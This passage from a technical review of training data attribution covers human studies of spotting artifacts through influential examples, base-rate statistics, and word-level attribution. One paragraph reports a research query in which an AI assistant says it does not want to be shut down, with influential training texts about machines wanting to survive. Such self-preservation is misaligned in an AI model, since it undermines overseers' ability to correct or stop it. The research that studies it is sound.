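- Pronouns: they kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and changed the rest to "they", "them" and "their".

In the test reviews, these words no longer predicted the label, so a model that relied on them made mistakes.

Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning took part, all with experience of similar models. Each student did three tasks, each with a different artifact and a different kind of explanation, paired at random. In every task, the student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified.

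The first kind of explanation listed influential training reviews, ranked by relative influence. The second, feature attribution, highlighted the important words in the misclassified review itself. The third, training-feature attribution, highlighted the important words in the influential training reviews. The students had to name the most likely artifacts and the label that went with each. They could also type in their own text and see what the model predicted.

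| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Matched to the right label | Inputs tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students found almost none of the inserted words when they had only the influential reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't explain how they scored partly correct answers, but the 3.7% average would result if one student found two of six words and the other eight found none. The perfect score for labels is therefore probably based on very few answers.

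Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that students who had only the influential reviews mostly gave up early. Although they spent about as long as they did with feature attribution, they tried less than a third as many inputs on the model, perhaps because they had few guesses worth testing.

The influential reviews probably did contain the inserted words, so bad scores are unlikely to explain this result. Training-feature attribution used the same ranking method, and with its highlights the students identified nearly half of the artifacts. In the adjective version, almost every positive training review contained one of the six words, whatever its rank, so the students had the evidence in front of them and missed it.

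The students also had help that a developer would lack. They knew there was an artifact, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues had told them it linked the sentiment to specific words. For a developer with an unexplained error, the artifact might involve a word, a style of writing or a data source, or there might be no artifact.

In other ways, the test was harder than real debugging. Participants had eight minutes for ten misclassified reviews, or 48 seconds for each review and its influential examples. Someone with a real fault to fix would probably spend much longer, and could count words or search the training set. The experiment is good evidence that people miss a shared word when they read quickly, but much weaker evidence about what they miss when they read patiently.

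The sample is also tiny. Each row of the table averages nine tasks, and only about three students saw each pairing of an explanation with an artifact. If the influential reviews happened to be paired with the hardest artifact more often than the other explanations were, their score would be lower. The gap between 3.7% and 47.0% is still hard to attribute to chance. The gap between the two kinds of highlighting is much less certain, and the researchers invented training-feature attribution themselves.

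Pezeshkpour and colleagues read the influential examples for a classifier of toxic tweets and noticed that the lists for correct and incorrect predictions differed, but they could not find anything wrong in the data. Their other methods later pointed to punctuation marks and several ordinary words.

Readers did better with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The model got "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" wrong, and the most influential training example for that question asked "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?". Several lists of influential examples showed the same kind of match, so the readers suspected that the model relied on the form of the question. This pattern was probably easier to spot because the questions are short and the one the model got wrong has the same form as the training example.

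### Two hundred people judge a model

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked a larger group an easier question, which was whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning.

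Some of the models relied on an artifact that Adebayo and colleagues had added to the training images of one class. The artifacts used across the paper were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. A model counted as reliant if adding the artifact to images it had assigned to other classes made it reassign more than 85% of them to the artifact's class. A model counted as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

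Adebayo and colleagues warned one group of participants about possible artifacts but not the other. Participants then rated each model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
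| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Among participants who got no warning, those who saw influential images rated the reliant model one point lower than those who saw no explanation, and Adebayo and colleagues mark this rating as statistically significant. But the normal model's rating also fell, from 4 to 3. The influential images seem to have made people more cautious about both models without helping them tell which one had the problem. Adding a warning didn't change this. The only group that clearly rejected the reliant model had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies.

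These ratings are only indirect evidence of what participants noticed when they read the examples. Adebayo and colleagues did not score participants on naming the artifact, so someone could have noticed the tag and still chosen 3. The influence scores also came from a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs correlated at 0.87, so the lists may not always have shown what the network relied on. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the shared pattern than the students' results, even though it has more than 20 times as many participants.

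Adebayo and colleagues raise another difficulty, which arises before anyone reads the influential examples. They consider a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays. In its training data, all the images of children who had not reached puberty have a hospital's tag. To discover the problem from influential examples, a developer has to pick a query image with a tag and then notice that the most influential training images have tags too. A developer who doesn't suspect the tag has no particular reason to pick such an image.

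One test of how much the query matters used an automatic measure, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the query's own class. When the queries had no artifact, this measure did not distinguish the model that relied on the artifact from a normal one. When the queries had the artifact, the share rose for the reliant model. A developer could easily mistake that for a good sign, since influential images from the right class look like sensible reasons for a prediction. But the measure depends only on class, so a person looking at the images might notice more.

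The students in the film review experiment didn't face this difficulty, because the researchers had put the artifacts into the test reviews. Adebayo and colleagues note that in earlier demonstrations, including the one by Guo and colleagues with FastIF, researchers also looked for artifacts they already knew about. Such demonstrations show that people can use a list of influential examples to confirm a suspicion, which is easier than working out what to suspect.

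Human studies since then seem to be rare. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) includes a survey about the training data of a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score a language model's answers. People compared the 100 examples that influence functions ranked highest with 100 random ones to judge which were mislabelled. Including random examples makes this a fairer test than using only the top-ranked ones. But people can judge labels one at a time, so the survey doesn't test whether they can find a pattern shared by the examples.

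### What developers say they want

Few developers appear to have tried any of this. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed six people who built machine learning models and four who used them, in areas such as healthcare, recruitment and autonomous driving. None of the ten knew about training data attribution.

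When the interviewers explained the idea, most people liked it, but they differed about which training examples they would want to see. Some wanted faulty data, and others wanted examples similar to the query or close to the boundary between two classes. One healthcare developer doubted that a single example from a large dataset would tell them much and preferred information about the whole collection. Another suggested combining influential examples with feature attribution. A doctor would have been curious about the training data but had no time to look at it.

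Nguyen and colleagues recruited these people through their own contacts, and ten interviews can't show how common any opinion is. None of the participants had used the technique, so they were reacting to a description of it.

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports the same ten interviews and adds a survey of 31 people who had developed models. The survey participants imagined working on a bird identification app and a credit scoring system. For each product, a mock debugging tool showed them one wrong prediction and the training examples most relevant to it. They could change how the tool defined relevance and how many examples it displayed, from one to ten, and then submitted the settings they found most useful.

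Participants chose ten examples, the most on offer, in 39 of the 61 cases (64%). They chose five in another 10 cases (16%), and nobody chose one or two. The results were similar for both products. Participants said a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their idea about its cause. They wanted the group to be varied but small enough to "keep the analysis manageable".

Nguyen and colleagues limited people to ten examples to save computation, but so many chose the maximum that some might have wanted 20, or 100. They found no clear preference about what should make an example relevant. Upweighting the example received 39% of the choices, removing it 38% and changing its label 23%.

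The survey measures what people prefer, not whether it helps them. The wrong predictions came from real models, and participants did not have to find a known fault. Many still suggested a cause, for example that the training images were not diverse enough. Nguyen and colleagues found that these ideas came largely from participants' own experience and determined what they wanted to do with the data. Relying on experience could be a strength, because experienced developers often guess right. But someone could also read ten influential examples and settle on a plausible but wrong explanation, and the survey would not have revealed the mistake.

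### How researchers read lists from language models

Researchers who study language models have read many more influential examples than the participants in these studies did, usually to learn how a model generalises. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* includes a query in which an AI assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts had few words in common with the query but were related to its theme. In the most influential one, an AI called Hal talks about its loneliness and begs the crew to stay.

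This comparison suggests that how hard the pattern is to see depends on the model. A reader can find a repeated string of words with a text search, but has to understand the passages to see that they are all about machines that want to survive. If larger models generally rely on more abstract connections, as the comparison suggests, their influential examples may look more sensible while the pattern they share is harder to find.

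Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a more systematic procedure. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model had 80 queries, half of them factual questions and half simple maths problems. They limited the documents to 512 tokens because longer ones usually cover several topics and are hard to interpret. Before reading, they also divided each score by the size of the document's gradient to remove some of the noise. They then went through the top of the lists in three ways:

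1. They wrote keywords for every query, searched its top 100 documents for them and checked the hits by hand. For one arithmetic problem, any document that contained the digit 7 was a hit.
2. They had Command R+, a larger language model, look for the answer in the top 500 documents for each query, and checked its hits by hand. It found all the answers that they had found themselves, and some more.
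3. They had Command R+ describe how the top 500 documents for each maths problem related to it, using a list of labels such as "Code that contains arithmetic".

People could hardly have done all of this without help. For each model, the top 500 documents for each of 80 queries make 40,000 query-document pairs, or about 20 million tokens of text.

The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the maths problems, Ruis and colleagues found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Instead, they found documents that show how to solve such problems, and they call this shared content procedural knowledge. The top 100 documents included at least one that explains how to calculate the slope of a line in code or mathematical notation for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller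 model, and for all 20 with the larger.

Ruis and colleagues had evidence of a common factor before they read any of the documents. The influence scores of the 5 million documents tended to be correlated between two problems that needed the same kind of calculation, but not between most pairs of factual questions. The researchers could tell from the scores that the lists for two slope problems had something in common, and reading the documents suggested what it was. But they think part of the correlation came from the way the reasoning steps were formatted.

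For at least one feature, the source of each document, they also compared the top documents with the pretraining data as a whole. The top documents contained about ten times as much material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as a random draw would. Without that comparison, a reader who saw many StackExchange pages in the list couldn't know whether the model relied on them or the training data contained a lot of them.

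Command R+ was less reliable at describing documents than at finding answers. It labelled almost every document as spelling out several steps of reasoning, so Ruis and colleagues discarded the results for that label. For the arithmetic problems, its most common label was the vague "Other types of maths", which it used 5,765 times. A preset list of labels works for counting patterns that researchers already have in mind. Command R+ could also make up its own labels under "Other", but in thousands of descriptions for the slope problems, it used that option only 15 times for the smaller model and 12 times for the larger.

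Keywords have a similar limitation, since they can miss documents in other languages. One document that answered a factual question was a Portuguese news report about a climber, which gives the height of Mount Everest. Ruis and colleagues found such documents only when a name or number happened to match their keywords, and they believe they missed most of them.

Some lists may have no meaningful pattern at the top. For one maths problem whose influence was unusually concentrated in a few documents, the highest-ranked document was unrelated to the question. A reader who expects every influential example to make sense could waste a lot of time on such a document, or invent a connection.

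Nobody planted a pattern in the pretraining data, so there is no way to count the patterns the researchers missed. Their success is consistent with the students' failure, because the researchers had more time, a specific hypothesis, dozens of related queries and a language model to help with the reading, while the students had ten reviews and about eight minutes.

Most researchers still read a few lists by eye. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) examines the training examples with the highest scores for models that answer questions about images. For a query where the model's answer is "jeans", the three most influential examples are also associated with jeans, a connection that is easy to see and believe. For a chest X-ray, the influential examples include an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and other abnormalities. The paper interprets these examples as retaining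 related medical evidence even when the diagnosis differs. That may be right, but the description is broad enough to fit a great many abnormal chest X-rays. A reader would need to see some with low influence scores to judge whether it distinguishes the influential examples.

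## Why the shared pattern is hard to see

The time limit was only part of the reason the students missed the inserted words in the film reviews. A patient reader with accurate scores would still have difficulty, because a score doesn't show why an example is influential, and ten examples are weak evidence of a pattern.

### One number for many parameters

An influence score is a sum over the model's parameters. With the Hessian set to the identity, each term is minus the product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient for that parameter. Suppose the query's gradient is (2, 1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3). Both examples score −6, so they look equally helpful, although they affect the query through entirely different parameters.

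A developer could print the separate terms but would learn little from them, because a single weight in a neural network rarely corresponds to a word or a style of writing.

Some of the terms also come from parameters that barely matter. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) calls this the cancellation effect. Its example is a linear model with a separate feature for each training example and a bias, a constant added to every prediction. If half of 1,000 training examples have the target +1 and half have −1, each example has a nonzero gradient for the bias, but these gradients sum to zero, so the bias never changes. If the query is a copy of one training example, TracIn's bias term makes 500 examples look helpful and 500 look harmful, though only one of them affected the model's prediction for the query.

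Yeh and colleagues measured this cancellation in a small classifier of news articles. They added up the sizes of all the examples' pulls on a set of parameters and divided the total by how far those parameters moved. The ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. They also found more cancellation in later layers, which matters because developers of large models often use only the last layer to save computation. Deleting the examples that ranked highest on last-layer scores often changed the prediction very little. A reader could find no pattern in such a list because the examples don't share one.

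### Coincidences in a short list

Any ten film reviews have a lot in common. Suppose a classifier gets a review wrong and the developer reads the ten most influential training reviews. Eight contain an exclamation mark, and five contain a numeric rating such as "3/10". The exclamation marks are easier to notice, but 70% of all the training reviews contain one. The probability that at least eight of ten random reviews would contain one is

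P = Σ C(10, j) · 0.7ʲ · 0.3¹⁰⁻ʲ, over j = 8, 9, 10

which comes to 38%. Only 5% of the training reviews contain a numeric rating, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.006% for five or more in ten. The five ratings are therefore far stronger evidence than the eight exclamation marks. A reader who sees only the ten reviews can't tell, because the list doesn't include the base rates.

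The ratings are less impressive if the reader found them by looking for anything unusual. A review has thousands of features a reader might notice, including words, phrases, names, spelling and length. If there are 10,000 such features, each with a base rate of 5%, then on average about 0.6 of them will appear in five or more of ten random reviews. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about 47%. Real features often occur together, so one coincidence may come with several others and look even more convincing.

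The table shows how the number of coincidences depends on the length of the list. Every feature has a base rate of 5%.

| Reviews with the feature | Probability for one feature | Expected number among 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 10 | 0.006% | 0.6 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 |
| At least 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 115 |
| At least 6 of 20 | 0.03% | 3.3 |
| At least 15 of 50 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 |

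If half of the influential reviews contain a rating, reading 20 instead of 10 practically rules out chance. It also helps if the developer suspected numeric ratings before opening the list, because they are then testing one feature instead of 10,000, and the probability of 0.006% needs no correction for multiple tests.

The developer needs a comparison set of training examples that are not influential to find out how common the feature is. With 200 reviews, an estimated base rate of 5% is accurate to within about three percentage points. The comparison set should have the same mix of labels as the list of influential examples. If numeric ratings appear in 5% of all reviews but 20% of negative ones, and all ten influential reviews are negative, the probability that five or more contain a rating by chance rises from 0.006% to 3.3%.

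Comparing influential examples only with others that have the same labels can also hide an artifact. In the students' task with inserted adjectives, the influential positive reviews would have looked like any other positive reviews, and the adjectives would have stood out only against the negative ones. It is safer to use two comparison sets, one with the same labels and one with the opposite.

### How many of the top ten have the property?

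Coincidences would matter less if nearly every example at the top of a list had the feature responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues tested how often this happens with properties that they could remove from the training data:

1. They chose a property and split the training corpus into sentences with it and sentences without it.
2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property.
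3. They kept the test cases that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, since the full model had probably learned these from the removed sentences.
4. They scored about 5 million training sentences for each remaining test case and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

Four of the properties were grammatical. Each test case was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and a model got it right if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

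- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?".

To rank the training sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues compared their influence on the two sentences in the pair. If s⁺ is the correct sentence and s⁻ the incorrect one, then in the notation used here

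contrast(z) = I(z, s⁻) − I(z, s⁺)

A high contrast means that extra weight on z favours the correct sentence over the incorrect one. If the training sentence "The boy hurt the dog" has a score of −5 on both the correct sentence "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect sentence "The boy hurt herself", it makes both more likely, but its contrast is 0 because the scores are equal. If "The king blamed himself" has a score of −3 on the correct sentence and +1 on the incorrect one, its contrast is 4. It therefore ranks above "The boy hurt the dog" by contrast, although it would rank below it by influence on the correct sentence alone.

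Sindlinger and colleagues trained the models from scratch, using the GPT-2 architecture and between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives results for the largest, which had 356 million parameters. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of test pairs each model got right; guessing would give 50%. The last three show the average percentage of the top ten that had the property.

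| Property | Right, full corpus | Right, property removed | Pairs kept | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

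K-FAC did best on all four properties, but its average list for a reflexive still contained about seven sentences with no reflexive. Most of these were grammatically related to the test sentence in some way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because "his" also has to match "the boy". A reader would have to recognise that link to see why the sentence is on the list.

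The exact percentages are uncertain. The figure for negative polarity items comes from only 33 pairs. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the sentence probabilities for length, which changes the pairs that qualify, K-FAC's figure fell to 27.5% on eight pairs, while its figure for reflexives rose to 46.2%. They found the question sentences with an automatic filter, but only 62% of the flagged sentences they checked by hand had the right structure. They also trained each model with a single random seed. But under both ways of choosing the pairs, K-FAC came out ahead and its lists for reflexives contained many other sentences.

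Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone, without the contrast, gave similar results for quantifiers and questions, but found considerably fewer sentences with the relevant property for reflexives and negative polarity items. The ordinary list of influential examples that most developers read would therefore be even harder to interpret for these last two.

A developer can use the same idea when a language model gives a wrong answer, by contrasting that answer with the right one. The idea is harder to use for finding an unknown artifact. To test whether a classifier relies on exclamation marks, for example, the developer would need two versions of the query, one with the mark and one without, and would only write them if they already suspected exclamation marks.

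### Several reasons in one list

The influential examples on a list may also share no single feature. Sindlinger and colleagues saw this most clearly with facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for three wordings of the question. They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

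Most of the influential sentences for a fact like this one do not mention both entities, here Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both entities, and 66% contained only one. Between 4 and 9% expressed the same relation with a different entity, such as "capital of" with Germany, and another 2 to 13% contained the relation with neither entity. Even with the best method, at most 26% contained both, or 35% for a model trained on the other corpus.

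The sentences with only one entity may also matter. They are much more common than sentences with both, and a model can learn from them that France is a likely answer to questions about countries. In their retraining test, Sindlinger and colleagues also removed many of these sentences for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions. The model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned 659 of the facts they considered. The model trained on the filtered version got 261 of these wrong but learned 158 facts that the full model had not. The net loss was only 3.2 percentage points of all the facts considered, even though removing the sentences changed the answers to hundreds of questions.

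Coincidences are much harder to rule out when examples are influential for different reasons. Suppose three of the ten most influential reviews contain a numeric rating and the other seven are on the list for other reasons. According to the table of coincidences, about 115 of the 10,000 features would appear in at least three of ten random reviews, so the rating would be hard to distinguish from a coincidence. If the same proportion held in a list of 50, 15 reviews would contain a rating, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Reading further down the list helps only if the proportion does hold, and lower-ranked examples may be less relevant.

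Sorting the examples into groups before looking for a pattern could also help. Even a simple split into sentences with both entities, one entity or neither makes the fact lists easier to understand. But Sindlinger and colleagues knew what to sort by because they knew which fact they were asking about, while someone with an unexplained error would have to invent the groups.

### Shared words and unusual examples

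Influential texts often share words with the query, which can distract from a broader pattern. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because the usual query is a single piece of text, even when the developer is interested in a more general behaviour.

The standard check is BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. It doesn't use the model. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the same contrast, with BM25 scores in place of influence scores. For reflexives, every sentence in BM25's top ten had the property, compared with 30.3% of K-FAC's. This isn't surprising, since the two test sentences differ only in the reflexive, and the contrast removes everything they share. BM25 matched the best influence method for word order in questions and did worse on the other two properties.

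BM25 also did worse on facts, but that result depends on how the texts were ranked. Contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels out "Paris", so BM25 searches only for "France". It improved a lot when it used only the correct sentence. Earlier studies that Sindlinger and colleagues cite also found BM25 strong on facts. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on facts written from templates, and BM25 found the sources better than TracIn or embeddings did. In a study by Chang and colleagues, it was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact. However, such texts may have taught the model little, so these comparisons don't show that BM25 is better at finding influential texts. A text search is still a good first step for a developer who suspects a particular word, because it is fast and may find the word more reliably.

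Repeated words can also make a pattern look too narrow. Among the influential sentences that contained a reflexive, 96.3% had the same one as the query, so a developer who queried "himself" would rarely see "themselves". The model may have learned a pattern that covers reflexives in general, or it may have learned each one separately, as the repetition would suggest. The developer could check by computing lists for several queries with different reflexives and comparing the sentences that contain no reflexive.

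Unusual examples can also hide the pattern. In a test with photographs of dogs and fish, Koh and Liang found a training image that contained both animals. The model's confidence on this image was 77%, the lowest for any training image, and the next lowest was 90%. This made the image very influential. When Koh and Liang changed it too slightly for a person to notice and retrained the model, its predictions flipped on 16 of 30 test photographs of a dog. Such an image might appear near the top of the list for many queries while revealing little about any one of them.

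Normalising the scores lowers the rank of these examples, but it can raise very short texts instead. Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalisation for the 22% of top sentences in the fact lists that had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A simple precaution is to score the training set for a few unrelated queries and set aside any example that ranks high for all of them. The remaining examples are more likely to be specific to the error.

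### Examples that help indirectly

Sometimes an influential example has no visible connection to the query. In the same test with dogs and fish, Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a neural network recognise a clownfish were photographs of dogs. A simpler model that compared images pixel by pixel also classified the clownfish correctly, but for that model the fish close to the query were mostly helpful and the dogs mostly harmful. A photograph of a dog can help by moving the boundary between the two classes, but this isn't visible in the photograph.

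Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied this kind of help across 15 grammatical patterns. They trained five language models, each with 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their initial weights. For each pattern, the researchers combined between 307 and 462 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences into one query. If m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, the loss on a pair is

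L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by σ(−m). A pair with m = 0, where the model favors neither side, has a weight of 0.5, while a pair that the model gets right by a wide margin, with m = 4, has a weight of 0.02. The query therefore gives more weight to pairs where the model is uncertain or wrong.

Dai and colleagues used hand-written rules to find direct evidence, their term for sentences that contain the pattern itself. Direct evidence was more common among the most influential sentences than in the whole corpus. But across patterns, it made up a median of only 5.7% of the top 60,000 sentences, and at most 34.1%. At 5.7%, a random sample of ten of these sentences would contain no direct evidence more than half the time. The share may be higher at the very top of the ranking.

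There are two reasons not to take the 5.7% at face value. First, only five of the 15 patterns had as many as 60,000 direct sentences in the corpus, so the share for the others could not have come close to 100%. Second, some of the rules were narrow. In one test pair, the model should prefer "this sketch" to "this sketches", and one of the influential sentences contains "those products". That sentence follows the same rule of grammar, and a reader would probably see the connection easily, but Dai and colleagues count it as indirect because "products" isn't in the test's vocabulary.

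Other connections are less obvious. One difficult test pair contains a sentence in which patients "who can sell some couch" didn't investigate "themselves", and an ungrammatical version that uses "itself". One of the influential sentences is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It also uses "themselves", but it lacks the clause between subject and verb that makes the test pair difficult. It could teach the model part of the pattern, but someone who expected complete examples might dismiss it.

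To check that the indirect sentences mattered, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential of them for each pattern and retrained with the same initial weights and data order. For comparison, they also removed random sentences matched for length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern and every model. Averaged over the five models, the additional drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across patterns, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the top 60,000 sentences ranked by BM25 did. For the five patterns with enough direct sentences, removing 60,000 of those at random also had less effect than removing the influential indirect ones.

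This is good evidence that sentences without the pattern can still be responsible for the behaviour, so a developer shouldn't dismiss an influential example just because it looks irrelevant. But the retraining tests 60,000 sentences together, and any ten of them could be useless. The drops were largest for patterns the models had barely learned, including one where they chose the correct sentence only 31% of the time. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand how many direct examples their rules had missed.

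The indirect sentences had more in common in grammatical structure than in vocabulary. Their BM25 similarity to the test sentences, which measures shared vocabulary, was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the matched random sentences. To compare structure, Dai and colleagues used the rules for direct evidence, each of which consists of several conditions, and counted how many of the structural conditions each sentence met. For the 11 patterns where this measure varied, the indirect sentences met a median of 4.7 times as many as the random ones.

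No reader would have found this by going through 60,000 sentences. Dai and colleagues found it with a program that analyses grammar, a matched comparison set and a theory of which structures might matter. They point out that most areas have no such theory. When an influential text doesn't state the fact the model learned, it is unclear whether the model learned something from the text or the attribution method is wrong. A developer has the same problem when an apparently irrelevant tweet appears in the list of influential examples for a toxicity classifier.

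Comparing lists can reveal a connection before anyone can describe it. On average, two patterns from the same grammatical category shared 11.7% of their indirect sentences, compared with 5.8% for patterns from different categories. Grouping the patterns by this overlap recovered three of the five categories that contained more than one pattern. A developer with dozens of unexplained errors could compute the same overlap to see which errors probably have a common cause, and then read the lists for those errors together.

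### Why the hospital case was easier

The four children in Koh and Liang's readmission data are the best-known example of a pattern that influence functions made obvious, and they presented almost none of these difficulties. Only four of about 20,000 patients were children, a base rate of 0.02%. The probability that four random patients would all be children is about 1 in 7 quadrillion, so even a search through thousands of features wouldn't produce such a match by accident. The four undoubtedly shared other features too. Any feature that 90% of patients have, for instance, would be common to all four about 66% of the time. Only the base rates show that age matters more than these other features.

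The data also had named columns, including one for whether the patient was a child, so a program could have quickly compared the four patients with the rest column by column. Without a column for age, someone would have had to infer it from the diagnoses and treatments. A film review has no columns, so the reader has to think of a feature before anyone can count it. The linear model also helped, because it made the influence of the four patients easier to trace to a column.

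The size of the group may have mattered most. With so few children in the data, each one had a large effect on how the model treated children, and the steep drop in scores after the fourth patient showed where the relevant part of the list ended. If the training set had contained 2,000 children with the same skewed readmission rate, removing any one of them would have changed little, and the top of the list would probably have been a mixture of children and unusual adults. Artifacts in text are often spread across many examples in this way. The inserted adjectives were in almost every positive review, so what the model learned from the adjectives didn't depend on any small group of reviews.

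## Highlighting the features that made an example influential

A list of influential examples doesn't show which words to look at. Training-feature attribution scores each word in an influential example by how much it contributed to that example's influence. The method helped the students find nearly half of the words inserted in the film reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed it for text classifiers, and other researchers have tried similar methods on images and language models.

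### A score for each word

In a simple linear model, the influence score is exactly the sum of contributions from individual features. Suppose a developer uses a logistic regression with no bias, whose features are only the words and punctuation marks present in a tweet, and ranks training examples by the gradient dot product. The score is then a sum over the features that the query and the training tweet share. The query "yo! that's sick" and the training tweet "shut up!" share only the exclamation mark, so all the influence comes from it.

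A network such as BERT represents each word by a list of numbers, the word's embedding, and then mixes information from all the words in the text. The score no longer splits so neatly, but a gradient can estimate each word's contribution:

1. Score the training set for the query and pick an influential example z.
2. Keep the model, the query and the example's label fixed, and compute the gradient of the influence score with respect to the embedding eₜ of each word in the example, ∂I(z, q)/∂eₜ.
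3. Average the entries of this gradient to get one number per word.
4. Rank the words by that number and highlight the top ones.

Averaging the gradient's entries for a word gives a rough idea of whether the word raises or lowers the score, although large entries with opposite signs can cancel. Koh and Liang had already used the same kind of gradient to work out how to alter a training image to change the model's predictions.

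A plain gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change in a word's embedding. If the score rises steeply as the embedding moves away from a neutral starting point and then levels off, the gradient at the actual embedding is close to zero, even though the word contributed a lot. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, adds up the gradients along the path from the neutral point to the actual embedding.

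A developer can also retrieve training examples with an existing method, such as relative influence or distance in the model's representation space, and then use an ordinary saliency method to highlight the words behind the model's prediction for each example. This is easier to set up, but an example gets the same highlights for every query that retrieves it, whereas the gradient of the influence score depends on the query.

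Yeh and colleagues get an exact sum from a network by computing TracIn scores from the embedding gradients alone. A text has a nonzero gradient only for the embeddings of words it contains, so at each checkpoint the score is

TracIn-WE(z, q) = η Σ ∇_w L(q)ᵀ ∇_w L(z), over the words w that occur in both texts

where ∇_w is the gradient with respect to the embedding of w. In one of their examples, a training comment with the label "non-toxic" contains both "lazy" and "end". For a toxic query that calls someone "too lazy to remember anything", the comment scores −9.2, which means harmful in TracIn's convention, and "lazy" contributes −7.6 of that. For another toxic query, it scores −3.45, and "end" contributes −3.12. The second query also contains "lazy", in the phrase "the lazy days of summer", but there the word contributes only −0.25. The same comment is therefore harmful to the two queries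 for different reasons, and the contribution of a shared word depends on its context.

BERT adds the same markers at the start and end of every text, so TracIn-WE can detect influence between texts that have no words in common. In those cases, it doesn't show which words were responsible. Yeh and colleagues report that TracIn-WE did 4 to 10 times better than existing methods in tests that involved removing influential examples and retraining.

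### Three displays and a procedure

Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest three ways to present the results:

- Heatmaps: show the examples from the top and bottom of the ranking, with each word coloured by its score.
- Word counts: take the highest-scoring word from each of these examples and sort the words by how often they appear.
- A discriminator: train a logistic regression to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones by the words they contain, and list the words with the largest weights.

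Counts and discriminators suit artifacts that consist of single words. Heatmaps are for more abstract patterns, such as the form of a question, which a person still has to recognise. The displays fit into a procedure of four steps:

1. Build a validation set, from an ordinary split of the data or from deliberately difficult cases.
2. For every example in it, find the important words in the text itself, the influential training examples, and the important words in those.
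3. Combine the word rankings over the whole set to find single-word artifacts, and inspect the heatmaps for abstract ones.
4. Change the suspected feature in the validation data and observe the effect on predictions.

The third step combines rankings instead of raw scores, so the developer doesn't have to choose a cut-off for each example.

### Counting words in ten reviews

An invented case shows why the discriminator needs the least influential examples. Suppose a classifier mistakes a positive review ending in "4/10" for a negative one. The developer takes ten negative training reviews: the five most harmful and five with influence scores near zero.

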